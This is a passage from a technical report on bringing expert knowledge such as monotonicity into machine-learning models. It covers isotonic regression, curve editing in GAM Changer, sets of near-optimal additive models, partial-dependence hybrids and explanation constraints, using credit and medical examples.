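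Poursanidis and colleagues also compared their constrained polynomials with the best models from an automated search over standard methods. For the search, the table shows results with default settings. The press-hardening constraints come from *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge*; one is that sheet metal should become harder the longer it is quenched. Errors are cross-validated root-mean-square errors, in the units of the predicted quantity.

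| Predicted quantity | Measurements | Constraints broken by the unconstrained model | Error, unconstrained | Error, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness after press hardening | 60 | 3 of 3 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| Roughness after brushing | 125 | 7.8 of 10 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Cutting force in milling, alloy 7075 | 80 | 5 of 7 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Roughness after milling, alloy 7075 | 80 | 4.8 of 7 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

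The unconstrained models broke most of the constraints, but this count overstates the problem because it includes any constraint that fails somewhere. In the brushing example, the failures covered only very small regions. The constrained models had larger errors in three of the four rows. Part of the difference may come from using polynomials, since the automated search could choose among many kinds of model. Still, the error for roughness after milling rose by 31%, which is a reason to check that model's constraints again.

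### Isotonic regression, step by step

In these sessions the team retrained the model after each objection. For a single curve, isotonic regression is quicker. Given the credit curve's values A₀ to A₄, it looks for the values t₀ to t₄ that minimise

w₀(t₀ − A₀)² + w₁(t₁ − A₁)² + … + w₄(t₄ − A₄)²

under the condition t₀ ≤ t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ t₃ ≤ t₄. The weights w determine how strongly each value resists being moved.

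The standard algorithm reads the curve from left to right. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two, replacing both with their average. With equal weights, the credit curve of 0.10, 0.18, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.27 changes as follows.

1. The values 0.10 and 0.18 are in order and stay.
2. The next value, 0.15, is lower than 0.18. Both become 0.165, which is still above 0.10.
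3. The value 0.30 is above 0.165 and stays.
4. The last value, 0.27, is lower than 0.30. Both become 0.285.

The result is 0.10, 0.165, 0.165, 0.285, 0.285. Averaging two values adds less to the sum of squares than moving one value the whole way. Raising 0.15 to 0.18 would add 0.03² = 0.0009, but moving both values to 0.165 adds only 2 × 0.015² = 0.00045.

Pooling can also extend to earlier values. If the risk at two past-due payments were 0.01, its average with 0.18 would be 0.095. That is below the 0.10 at zero payments, so the algorithm would pool all three values at about 0.097.

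Equal weights treat a rare number of past-due payments like a common one. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 50 have no past-due payments, 30 have one, 10 have two, 7 have three and 3 have four. With these numbers as weights, the pooled values become

(30 × 0.18 + 10 × 0.15) / 40 = 0.1725 and (7 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.27) / 10 = 0.291.

Both lie closer to the value with more applicants. These weights also keep the curve's average over the 100 applicants at 0.1481. Equal weights would lower it to 0.1445.

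Weighting by the number of cases is the natural choice for a generalized additive model, because each part of a curve depends mainly on the cases that fall there. The choice is less obvious for partial dependence, where every point averages predictions for all 100 applicants. But the model was fitted to few cases with rare values, so there is still some reason to give those values less weight.

With either set of weights, the curve becomes a staircase in which the second and fourth past-due payments add no risk. Smooth monotone curves, such as Link and colleagues' constrained polynomials, avoid these steps but may also remove a real plateau.

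### When the whole curve runs the wrong way

Isotonic regression works well when a mostly rising curve has a few dips, but it flattens a curve that falls throughout. Suppose the expert knows that the curve should rise, but the base model has learned the values 0.30, 0.27, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.10. The algorithm pools the first two values at their mean, 0.285. The third value is lower than that, so the algorithm adds it to the pool, and it does the same with the fourth and fifth. Every point ends up at 0.20, the mean of the original curve.

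Any curve that falls throughout also becomes a flat line, because the average of the values pooled so far is always higher than the next value. Weights change only the height of the line. With the 100 applicants above, it would lie at 0.2625.

The expert said that past-due payments increase risk, but the fitted target is a flat line, which satisfies her inequality while giving those payments no effect. If Tan and colleagues had applied the same correction to their rising curve for time since the last new account, the target would have removed the feature's average effect instead of reversing it.

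Using a smooth curve or a parametric form does not help. The closest straight line to the falling curve that does not itself fall is again flat, at 0.20. Retraining the model may not help either. If a linear model's best coefficient for a feature is negative and the expert allows only zero or more, the best allowed coefficient is zero under the usual loss functions. This holds even if all other coefficients are refitted, provided they are unconstrained.

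The base model can supply the missing numbers only where its curve already runs at least partly in the direction the expert expects. Otherwise, to get a slope, the expert could name a minimum increase per payment, as in the margins that Altendorf and colleagues tried, or the bank could collect better data. The bank can detect the problem by comparing the corrected curve with the original. If a curve that used to vary is now flat, the original ran against the direction the expert expects, and someone should find out why.

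### Editing curves by hand

Experts may also want to choose the correction themselves. In *GAM Changer*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) presented a browser-based program for editing the curves of a generalized additive model. The user selects part of a curve and clicks a tool. The table applies the main tools to the credit example, assuming that the curve belongs to an additive model and that the user has selected the part from one to three past-due payments.

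| Tool | Effect on the selected part | 0.18, 0.15, 0.30 become |
|---|---|---|
| Move | shifts all values up or down | 0.20, 0.17, 0.32 (shifted by 0.02) |
| Interpolate | draws a straight line between the ends | 0.18, 0.24, 0.30 |
| Make increasing | applies isotonic regression, weighted by the number of cases | 0.1725, 0.1725, 0.30 |
| Align left | repeats the leftmost value | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
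| Delete | sets the part to the curve's average | 0.148, 0.148, 0.148 |

After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for all loaded cases, for the selected cases or for a subgroup such as women. It also lists other features that are distributed unusually among the selected cases. The user can undo any edit and must confirm all edits before saving the model.

*Interpretability, Then What?* describes how a team edited a model that predicts whether a patient will die of pneumonia. The model learned from the records of 14,199 patients. A machine-learning researcher operated the editing program and discussed each change with a physician and two other researchers. The curve for age showed predicted risk dropping sharply after 100, to about the level for patients 30 years younger. The group raised this part of the curve to the level for slightly younger patients. Of the 5,000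 cases loaded into the program, 28 were in the edited age range, and the edit turned two correct predictions into false alarms. Most of the affected patients were women, who live longer on average.

The curve also jumped between 86 and 87, where the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89%. The group replaced this part of the curve with a straight line from 81 to 87. Finally, the model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This pattern is probably real, because people with asthma tend to receive care earlier and more intensively. But a hospital that used the model to decide on admissions would deny them the care that lowers their risk, so the group deleted the effect.

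Asthma is a small example of the wrong-direction case, since the feature has only two values. Deleting the term gives both values the same effect, as isotonic regression would have. The team calls the deletion conservative and concedes that asthma might raise the risk, but they could not get an estimate of the increase from either the model or the physician.

The case also shows that accuracy on past records cannot settle whether an edit is right, because the records contain deaths among patients who received treatment, while the hospital needs to know who would be in danger without treatment. Wang and colleagues expect the change for patients over 100 to make the model generalise better, but they have no data to support this. They had presented the same three edits as a hypothetical scenario in 2021, so the later session suggests that a physician finds the edits reasonable but is not evidence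 that physicians discover such errors by themselves.

After discussion with the researchers, a physician personally edited a second model, which predicts which children in a hospital need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The risk should only rise as the breathing rate increases above normal, but the model's curve fluctuated. The physician corrected it with the increasing tool, which stops a curve from falling, instead of replacing it with a straight line. A straight line would have removed a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably do not have sepsis. The increasing tool changed the curve less and kept this plateau, which the physician recognised as meaningful only on seeing it.

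For low blood pressure, the physician deliberately accepted more false alarms. Readings far below normal are often measurement errors, but missing a case of sepsis would be worse than a false alarm. This edit reflects a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, as well as knowledge about the disease.

Seven data scientists also tried the program for about an hour each. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all already used additive models. They edited a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the program 7.00 for enjoyment, 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for how easy it was to understand. Everyone gave the monotonicity and deletion tools the top rating. Two participants said they already had to remove odd patterns at work because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants.

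The participants disagreed about the edits. The model's predicted chance of repayment rose as debt grew from 0% to 3% of income, and one suggested task was to raise the low end of the curve. Five participants thought the pattern made sense, because people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed it anyway, one to make the curve monotone and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. A third wanted to ask finance experts first, and a fourth kept the pattern.

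The seven participants volunteered from the user community of a library for such models, so they were probably sympathetic to the tool. They also worked from a list of tasks that included making the credit score curve monotone. The study shows that data scientists can use the program and like it, but it did not test whether their edits improve a model. The disagreement over low debt suggests that the result would depend on who does the editing.

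### Choosing among equally accurate models

Moving one curve in GAM Changer leaves the others unchanged, even though training fitted them together. If two features carry similar information, an error in one curve may offset an error in the other, and correcting only one of them then makes the predictions worse.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding the many different models that fit the same data almost equally well. The method first finds the model with the lowest loss, a measure that combines prediction errors with penalties for large and uneven curves. It then describes the set of all models whose loss is within a small margin, such as 1%, of the lowest. Experts can choose any model from this set.

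Each curve is a staircase, and the heights of all the steps in all the curves form one long list of numbers, ω. Near its minimum, the loss has roughly the shape of a bowl, so the good models fill roughly an ellipsoid:

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω_c is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q describes how fast the loss grows as the heights change, separately or together. With one typical setting, computing the ellipsoid took between 13 seconds and six and a half minutes on four data sets.

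To make curve j increasing, the method solves a quadratic programme, which means that it minimises a quadratic expression under linear conditions:

minimise (ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c), subject to ωⱼ,₀ ≤ ωⱼ,₁ ≤ ωⱼ,₂ ≤ …

The monotone model is accepted as a member of the set if the minimum is below 1. Otherwise, no model in the ellipsoid has the required shape, though a good monotone model could still exist just outside it, because the ellipsoid does not cover the whole set.

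Isotonic regression solves a similar problem with a simpler measure of distance. It adjusts one curve and penalizes the change to each value separately. The matrix Q also accounts for combinations of changes, which matters when features overlap.

Suppose the bank's model has a curve for past-due payments that wrongly falls by 0.3 between one and two payments, in log-odds. A related feature, late fees, has a step of +0.8. If Δa and Δb are the changes to the two steps, let the quadratic expression be

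20 × (Δa² + Δb² + 1.6 × Δa × Δb).

Removing the fall alone (Δa = 0.3, Δb = 0) gives 20 × 0.09 = 1.8, and the model fails the test. If the step for late fees also shrinks from 0.8 to 0.56 (Δb = −0.24), the result is 20 × 0.0324 = 0.65, and the model passes. The curve for past-due payments is the same in both cases. With a limit of 1% above the lowest loss, these results correspond to increases in loss of roughly 1.8% and 0.65%.

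Zhong and colleagues applied the method to 768 records from a diabetes data set. The curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60, and they assumed that a user wanted it to fall throughout. The programme found a model with a falling curve in 0.04 seconds. The other curves changed slightly in size, but almost all kept their trends.

A user can also draw any curve, and the method returns the closest model in the set, which may not have the requested shape. The team requested two curves that removed the blood-pressure jump in different ways. Both lay outside the set, and the closest models kept a small jump. The team also requested a curve that rose with body mass index, but the returned curve did not rise everywhere. An expert who needs a curve to rise or fall everywhere should impose that as a condition.

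The set also shows how strongly the data support a detail of a curve. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for a measure of lung function had a deep dip at a value of about 330. The dip appeared in 7,012 of 10,000 models drawn from the set, and in some of the others the curve jumped upwards at the same place. Only roughly three of the 24,508 patients (about 0.012%) have values there, so an expert can remove the dip without contradicting any real evidence.

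When the limit on loss was strict, models drawn at random from the set predicted new cases about as well as the best model. With a limit of 1% above the lowest loss, their average area under the ROC curve was 0.790 on the FICO data and 0.818 on the diabetes data, compared with 0.792 and 0.819 for the best model. With a limit of 10%, the FICO average fell to 0.770, so the claim of equal accuracy does not hold for looser limits. The team did not report test scores for the edited models.

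Staying close to the data helps when the expert objects to noise, as with the three intensive-care patients, but it could do harm in the asthma case. Predicting a low risk for patients with asthma fits the records better, so a method that adjusts all curves together could shift part of this effect to other features that are common among these patients. The asthma curve would look right, but the hospital might still turn them away. Editing only the asthma curve avoids this shift but fits the records less well. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on why the expert disagrees with the curve.

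Both methods require an additive model. Redrawing a curve distilled from Tan and colleagues' neural network would not change the network's predictions. Correcting the network itself takes a further step.

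## Fitting a known form to a model's partial dependence, from 2023

An expert who knows the formula of an effect, but not its constants, can get the constants by fitting the formula to the explanation curve of a flexible model such as a neural network. Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts (2025), in *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems forecasting*, use the model's partial dependence as this curve. They then build a hybrid model, the sum of the fitted formula and a flexible model for everything the formula leaves out. An earlier version, *Knowledge-Guided Additive Modeling for Supervised Regression* (2023), did not cover systems that change over time.

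It is hard to divide a hybrid model's prediction between the formula and the flexible part. Suppose the risk of default truly rises by 0.05 with each past-due payment. The formula could be 0.05k, or it could be 0.02k, with the flexible part supplying the other 0.03k. Both versions predict equally well, so the right constant cannot be determined from the prediction error. Some earlier methods keep the flexible part small with a penalty, whose weight is hard to choose. Claes and colleagues avoid the penalty by taking the constants from the partial dependence of a model that does not yet contain the formula.

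### When the curve keeps the expert's form

This works if the partial dependence has the same form as the effect. Let g(v) be the effect of the feature at value v, and let r(z) be the contribution of a case's other features z. If the two add up, the partial dependence is

A(v) = (1/n) · [g(v) + r(z₁) + … + g(v) + r(zₙ)] = g(v) + average of r

The average of r is the same for every v, so the curve is the true effect plus a constant. For example, if the effect is 0.05k and the other features contribute 0.08 on average, the curve is 0.05k + 0.08.

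If the effect multiplies the rest, the calculation gives

A(v) = (1/n) · [g(v) · r(z₁) + … + g(v) · r(zₙ)] = g(v) · average of r

This is a scaled copy of the effect, so it keeps the form, but a negative average turns the curve upside down and an average of zero flattens it, as in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. Friedman (2001) introduced partial dependence in *Greedy function approximation* and singled out the additive and multiplicative cases because the effect then has the same form for every observation.

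Other interactions can make the partial dependence lose the known form. Suppose an expert knows that risk jumps once, from a low level to a high one, but not where or by how much. Half of the bank's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and the jump comes later for the self-employed.

| Past-due payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
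| Self-employed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The expert is right about every applicant, but the average jumps twice. The least-squares fit with a single jump rises from 0.10 to 0.233 at two past-due payments. That jump is too small for both groups and comes too early for the self-employed.

Friedman suggests two checks for such cases. The first computes the partial dependence on the chosen feature and on all the other features together, then compares the sum or product of the two with the model's predictions. The second holds the other features at the values of a few randomly chosen cases and compares the resulting curves with the average curve. In the example, the second check would soon show both kinds of applicant.

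### Why the outcomes can give the wrong constants

It would be simpler to fit the formula directly to the outcomes, without a flexible model in between. The best prediction of the outcome from one feature x alone is

g(x) + average of r among cases with that value of x

If x is independent of the other features, this average is the same for every x, and a direct fit finds the right constants given enough data. When x is correlated with them, the average changes with x, and the fit adjusts the formula's constants to match that change. Partial dependence avoids this by averaging r over all cases at every value of x.

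Claes and colleagues demonstrate the difference with the artificial problem

y = −0.5·x₀ + x₁ + noise

The expert knows that the effect of x₀ is a straight line but not its slope. Cases with a high x₀ also tend to have a high x₁, which raises the outcome by more than x₀ lowers it. A line fitted to the outcomes therefore has an expected slope of

−0.5 + Cov(x₀, x₁) / Var(x₀) · 1 = −0.5 + 2.25 / 2 = 0.625

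This has the wrong sign. If a flexible model has learned the true function, its partial dependence on x₀ falls by 0.5 per unit, because the calculation changes x₀ and keeps each case's x₁ fixed.

The method thus assumes that the feature's effect is added to the rest of the true function, and that the rest does not depend on that feature. The first assumption restricts little without the second, since any function is the sum of a formula and whatever the formula misses. Fitting the formula directly also requires the feature to be independent of the others. Partial dependence does not require this in theory, but the flexible model has to separate the effects of correlated features, and it may have few cases to learn from.

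### From the curve to a data set and back

The algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Train a flexible model on the outcomes, using all features.
2. Compute its partial dependence at every value of the chosen feature in the training data. Each value and the height of the curve there form a pair, and the pairs are a new data set.
3. Fit the formula, plus a constant for the height, to these pairs by least squares.
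4. Subtract the fitted formula from the outcomes and train a flexible model on what remains.
5. Compute the partial dependence of this second model on the same feature. Add it to the fitted formula and fit the formula again to the sum.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times, then train a last flexible model on what remains. The prediction is the sum of the formula and this last model.

In the credit example, the least-squares line through the base model's curve was 0.108 + 0.046k. If the second model's partial dependence still rises by 0.01 per past-due payment, the first model underestimated the slope, and step 5 corrects it to 0.056. Claes and colleagues hope that repeating this process makes up for a poor first model, since each new model has less left to learn, but they do not prove that the constants converge to their true values.

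Unlike ordinary data, the pairs in step 2 all come from one model, so computing the curve at a thousand extra values adds no information about real outcomes. Ordinary standard errors from the fit in step 3 would therefore be far too small, and the algorithm gives no others. Cook, Gupton and colleagues, in a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City working paper, do attach standard errors to relationships estimated with an extension of partial dependence. Their approach gives the same coefficients as ordinary regression when the model is linear.

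### Tests with known constants

Claes and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of training a hybrid. The sequential method fits the formula to the outcomes once and trains the flexible part on what remains. The alternating method starts with the same fit, then switches between adjusting the formula slightly and updating the flexible part. The flexible part was a neural network, boosted trees or a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

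Their main test was a standard artificial problem named after Friedman:

y = a·sin(b·x₀x₁) + c·(x₂ − d)² + e·x₃ + f·x₄ + noise

Five other inputs have no effect. The methods were given the form of the sine term but not a or b, and had to learn everything else from 300 training cases. Claes and colleagues repeated the test with ten different sets of constants, first with independent inputs and then with correlated ones. Each cell below lists the mean squared error of the predictions, then the mean squared distance between the fitted and the true sine term. The noise alone contributes 1 to the prediction error.

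| Inputs and learner | No formula | Sequential | Alternating | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, neural network | 2.62 | 1.54 / 0.18 | 1.43 / 0.10 | 1.54 / 0.06 |
| Independent, boosted trees | 3.43 | 1.74 / 0.18 | 1.79 / 0.91 | 1.77 / 0.03 |
| Independent, random forest | 5.58 | 2.11 / 0.18 | 2.03 / 0.04 | 2.16 / 0.16 |
| Correlated, neural network | 2.77 | 2.07 / 1.35 | 1.95 / 0.49 | 2.24 / 0.17 |
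| Correlated, boosted trees | 4.49 | 2.90 / 1.35 | 2.67 / 0.51 | 2.54 / 0.03 |
| Correlated, random forest | 6.70 | 3.78 / 1.35 | 3.06 / 0.14 | 3.24 / 0.27 |

All hybrids predicted better than the same learner without the formula, often by a wide margin. With independent inputs, the way the team trained the hybrids hardly affected their predictions, so the gain came from the formula and not from partial dependence.

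Partial dependence made more difference to the sine term. With correlated inputs and boosted trees, fitting to partial dependence gave an error of 0.03, compared with 1.35 for the sequential method. With random forests, however, the alternating method came closer to the true term. The random forest was the least accurate learner without the formula, so its partial dependence was probably a poor source for the formula's constants.

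A more accurate formula did not always give better predictions. With correlated inputs and a neural network, the sequential hybrid had the least accurate sine term but predicted slightly better than the hybrid based on partial dependence. The flexible part of a hybrid can compensate for wrong constants in the formula. Claes and colleagues suspect that the flexible part also overfitted in their own method, which trains it fully in each round.

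The straight-line problem with a slope of −0.5 shows this compensation most clearly. Each method had 50 training cases. With a neural network, all three hybrids had a prediction error of 0.30, but the sequential method's slope was off by 224% on average, which agrees with the expected slope of 0.625. The alternating method's slope was off by 187% and that of partial dependence by 26%. The sequential and alternating hybrids therefore had the direction of the effect wrong, which a modeller would not have noticed from the prediction errors alone. With boosted trees and random forests, the slope error for partial dependence grew to 36% and 57%.

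The alternating method did much better when Claes and colleagues withheld x₀ from its flexible part, because that part could then no longer absorb the effect of x₀. Its slope was off by 16% with a neural network, 25% with boosted trees and 45% with a random forest, a smaller error than partial dependence gave with each model. But this approach requires the modeller to be sure that the formula contains the feature's whole effect. Partial dependence is more useful when the modeller does not want to rely on that assumption.

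The method also needs enough data to train a reasonable first model. With 30 training cases of the correlated Friedman problem, the hybrid built on a neural network's partial dependence estimated the constants less accurately than competing methods and lost its advantage over a network without the formula. With 60 cases it was competitive, and with more data its estimates of the constants were the most accurate. This weakness matters because people turn to expert knowledge especially when data are scarce.

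### Power plants and concrete

Nobody knew the true formula for two real data sets, one with 9,568 hourly measurements of a power plant's electrical output and the other with 1,030 measurements of the strength of concrete. For each, Claes and colleagues assumed a straight line for the feature that a random forest, trained on the full data set, had ranked as most important. This assumption therefore did not come from an expert, and the choice of feature drew on the test cases.

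When training and test cases came from the same range, the formula improved predictions little or not at all. On the power-plant data, the neural network had an error of 0.07, both alone and in all three hybrids. On the concrete data, all models had errors between 0.20 and 0.25. Claes and colleagues had standardised the outcomes, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

In a second setting, the test data were the quarter of cases with the lowest outcomes. The models trained on 100 of the other cases, so they had to predict values lower than any in their training data.

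| Data and learner | No formula | Sequential | Alternating | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant, neural network | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Power plant, boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Power plant, random forest | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Concrete, neural network | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Concrete, boosted trees | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Concrete, random forest | 1.89 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

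Outperforming plain trees is easy, because they cannot predict values below the lowest training outcome, while a straight line can. The lead over the other hybrids is more interesting, since they also used a straight line. Claes and colleagues do not explain this lead, but it probably comes from the choice of test cases. Where the line predicts a low outcome, the training data contain only cases that other features have lifted above the cut-off, which flattens a line fitted to the outcomes. A flexible model that uses those other features can partly account for the lift, so its partial dependence should stay closer to the true slope.

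### Systems that change over time

In the 2025 paper, Claes and colleagues also apply the method to systems that change over time. A swinging pendulum with friction follows the equation

acceleration = −c·sin(angle) − d·speed

A physicist may know that gravity contributes −c·sin(angle) to a pendulum's acceleration, but may not know c or how friction works. A neural network first learns to predict how the pendulum's state changes. Averaging its predicted acceleration over the observed speeds at each angle gives −c·sin(angle) plus a constant. The method fits c to this curve, and a second network learns the friction.

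The team simulated this pendulum, a population of predators and prey, and a reaction-diffusion system, in which two substances spread and react with each other. The main competing method was joint training, which adjusts the formula and the network at the same time, with or without a penalty that keeps the network's contribution small. The table shows the mean squared distance between the fitted and the true known part. Joint training was the best competing method in every row.

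| System | Known part | Partial dependence | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | effect of predators on prey | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pendulum | gravity | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Reaction-diffusion | spreading | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

On the pendulum problem, the partial dependence method estimated gravity about 230 times more accurately than the next best method, and it also predicted the motion best. Joint training needed its penalty to estimate gravity reasonably well, but the penalty made its predictions of the motion worse. A method with no such penalty to set is easier to use.

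On the reaction-diffusion system, the partial dependence method's error was about 140 times larger than that of the best competing method, and its predictions were also less accurate. Spreading and reaction both depend on the concentrations of the same two substances, so the unknown part uses the same features as the known one. The partial dependence curve therefore contains both effects, and the algorithm has no step that separates them. The team did not tune any method's settings for this system, which may account for some of the gap.

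### What the formula controls in the final model

The fitted formula is one part of the new model, and the expert's form holds only for that part. In the credit example, the line 0.108 + 0.046k gives a risk of 0.20 at two past-due payments, while the base model's curve gives 0.15. If outcomes in the training data support the lower figure, the flexible part learns to subtract 0.05 at two payments. The final model's partial dependence then returns to 0.15, which restores the dip the lender objected to.

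The formula also leaves the direction of the effect open unless the expert restricts the constants. If the base model's curve falls from 0.30 to 0.10, a line with a negative slope still fits it well, and the method accepts that line because the stated form allows both rising and falling lines.

If the last flexible model is not given the past-due payments feature, the formula is the only part that responds to it, and every applicant's ICE curve is a parallel copy of the formula's curve. This guarantees the expert's form for every applicant, which no method based on averages could do by itself.

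The guarantee reduces accuracy if the formula is incomplete. Claes and colleagues tested this with an outcome that depends on x₀ through 0.2·x₀² + sin(1.5·x₀), but gave the methods only the squared term. When the flexible part could use x₀, the hybrid based on partial dependence had an error of 0.34 with a neural network and 0.53 with boosted trees, slightly below the 0.37 and 0.55 of the same learners without any formula. Excluding x₀ from the flexible part raised the hybrid's errors to 0.56 and 0.99. In a 2026 comparison, Claes and colleagues also found that hybrids performed best on the additive Friedman problem, but generally worse than networks trained towards a target curve on non-additive problems.

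## Correcting a model from stated explanations, 2023 to 2025

A hybrid model contains the expert's formula as a separate part, but an ordinary neural network or a set of boosted trees does not. To bring a target curve into one of these ordinary models, a modeller can change the training objective, the training data or the finished model's predictions. The survey by Teso and colleagues lists 22 approaches to building human feedback into a model. Ten add a term to the training loss, six change the training data, and three correct the finished model by post-processing.

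### Conditions on an explanation

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of training models under constraints on their explanations. An explanation functional g takes a model h and a case x and returns numbers that explain the prediction, such as its slope in each feature. For each case, the expert allows a set C(x) of explanations, and the model satisfies the constraint if g(h, x) lies in C(x) for every x. A surrogate loss φ(h, x) measures how badly the model breaks the constraint at x and is zero where the constraint holds.

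The paper does not discuss monotonicity, but the definitions cover it. If the prediction should rise with feature k, then

g(h, x) = ∂h/∂xₖ, C(x) = [0, ∞), φ(h, x) = max(0, −∂h/∂xₖ)

Past-due payments are counted in whole numbers, so the change in predicted risk from one count to the next replaces the slope. Applicant C's predicted risk falls from 0.39 to 0.28 when past-due payments rise from one to two, so φ = 0.11 for that step.

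A target curve leads to narrower sets of allowed steps. The isotonic target for the credit model is flat between one payment and two, so the bank could allow only steps between −0.01 and 0.01 there. This condition would apply to each applicant separately, unlike the penalties on partial dependence that Claes and colleagues tested in 2026.

The expert's statement covers all possible cases, but a computer can check only a finite sample. Pukdee and colleagues therefore call a constraint learnable if, for any tolerance τ and any failure probability δ, some finite number of cases is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose average φ on new cases is within τ of the lowest possible value.

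Suppose φ is 1 for a case that breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the share of violations. If a model satisfies the constraint on all k cases in the sample, the share of violations among new cases is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

2Rₖ + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k)

where Rₖ grows with the variety of violations that the models can produce. For δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.33 with 20 cases, 0.12 with 150 and 0.02 with 5,000. Pukdee and colleagues mostly used 20 or 150 cases in their experiments. With 20, the bound allows the model to break the constraint for a third of new cases or more.

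A monotonicity constraint is easy to check on a larger sample because the same condition applies to every case. The bank can test it on thousands of past applicants without asking the expert again or knowing who defaulted. If the allowed explanations differed from case to case without any pattern, the bank could not infer anything about other cases from a sample.

### When a constraint saves labels

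A label is the known outcome of a training case, here whether the borrower defaulted. The main theorem in the paper concerns a model that makes the fewest errors on n labelled cases while keeping its average φ below a limit. Its error rate on new cases is at most the sum of three terms:

- the error rate of the best model that meets a slightly stricter limit,
- twice the complexity of the set of models that meet a slightly looser limit,
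- a term for sampling error, which shrinks as n grows.

Complexity here means how closely the models in a set can match random labels. If they can match them closely, many real labels are needed to distinguish patterns from noise. The constraint removes models from the set, so the same bound needs fewer labels. But if the expert is wrong, the constraint may also remove the accurate models, and the first term then stays high however many labels the bank collects.

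For linear models with a limit B on the size of the weights, the standard bound on complexity is B/√n. Pukdee and colleagues consider an expert who knows the direction of the weight vector to within an angle τ. If the data lie evenly on a sphere in d dimensions, this knowledge multiplies the bound by

p · sin τ + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf(√d · sin τ / √2)

and erf is the error function from statistics. With 100 features and an angle of 30 degrees, p is practically 1 and the factor is 0.5. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of n, a quarter of the labels then gives the same value.

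Knowing the sign of one effect saves much less. A similar calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that knowing the sign of one weight out of 100 reduces the complexity by about 0.25%. Knowing all 100 signs reduces it by about 29%, which halves the number of labels. A single statement such as "risk rises with past-due payments" is therefore more useful for making a model plausible than for saving data.

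The savings also depend on the data. In the linear case, the constraint helps little if the cases already vary mostly along the direction the expert describes, and more if they hardly vary along it.

The theorem for neural networks with one hidden layer assumes much more knowledge from the expert, who must supply the slopes in all features to within τ at practically every point. Even then, the new bound improves on the standard one only if τ is below two thirds of the average weight that the limit B allows each hidden node. No loan officer could supply slopes that precisely. Both results compare upper limits on complexity, so they do not prove that a constrained model will be more accurate.

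### Training two models in turn

The usual way to impose such a constraint is to add φ to the training loss as a penalty. In the experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, computing the gradient of this penalty took 2.5 times as long as computing the gradient of the ordinary loss, because φ already contains a gradient. They reduce the computing time by training two models in turn, starting from a base model trained on the labelled cases.

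1. A teacher model learns to reproduce the base model's predictions on unlabelled cases. Its loss also includes λ · max(0, average φ − τ), which pushes it away from those predictions where they break the constraint.
2. A student model learns from the labelled cases and from the teacher's predictions on the unlabelled ones.
3. The student takes the place of the base model, and the cycle starts again.

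The experiments used 2 to 10 rounds. In the credit example, the teacher would be a version of the bank's model with smaller dips. The student would learn from this teacher and from the recorded defaults. If those defaults support a dip, the student can relearn part of it, because the penalty applies only to the teacher.

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 100 features. A small neural network produced the outcomes, so they knew its exact slopes. They gave the method 1,000 unlabelled cases and the slopes for 20 cases. Alternating between teacher and student gave the lowest error when there were few labels, but ordinary self-training, which uses unlabelled cases without explanations, did equally well when there were many. On new cases, the alternating method's slopes were also closer to the true ones than those of a network trained with the penalty, which had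 not generalized the constraint beyond the 20 cases.

When the team added strong noise to the slopes, the penalty method did poorly, but the alternating method still beat self-training with few labels. Its advantage shrank as the number of features grew. The bound for linear models would suggest the opposite, but it assumes the expert's angular error stays the same as features are added.

Pukdee and colleagues also classified texts from YouTube and Yelp. The slopes came from rules of thumb, such as that the word "delicious" signals a positive review. The alternating method had the highest accuracy for most numbers of labels, in tests with 500 unlabelled texts, 150 texts with slopes and 40 repetitions. They plot the accuracies but don't give the size of the gain in numbers. None of their tests used an expert's statement about the shape of an effect.

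### Adding cases to the training data

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, change only the training data, so their method works with any model that the user can retrain. The expert corrects an attribution, which is the part of one prediction that a feature accounts for. In the simpler of their two versions, the attribution of feature k compares the feature's actual value with a baseline value b:

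Rₖ = f(x) − f(x with feature k set to b)

If the expert states that the attribution should be R*, and the correct prediction for x is its label y, then the prediction for x with feature k set to b should be y − R*. The method adds this changed case to the training data with the label y − R* and retrains the model.

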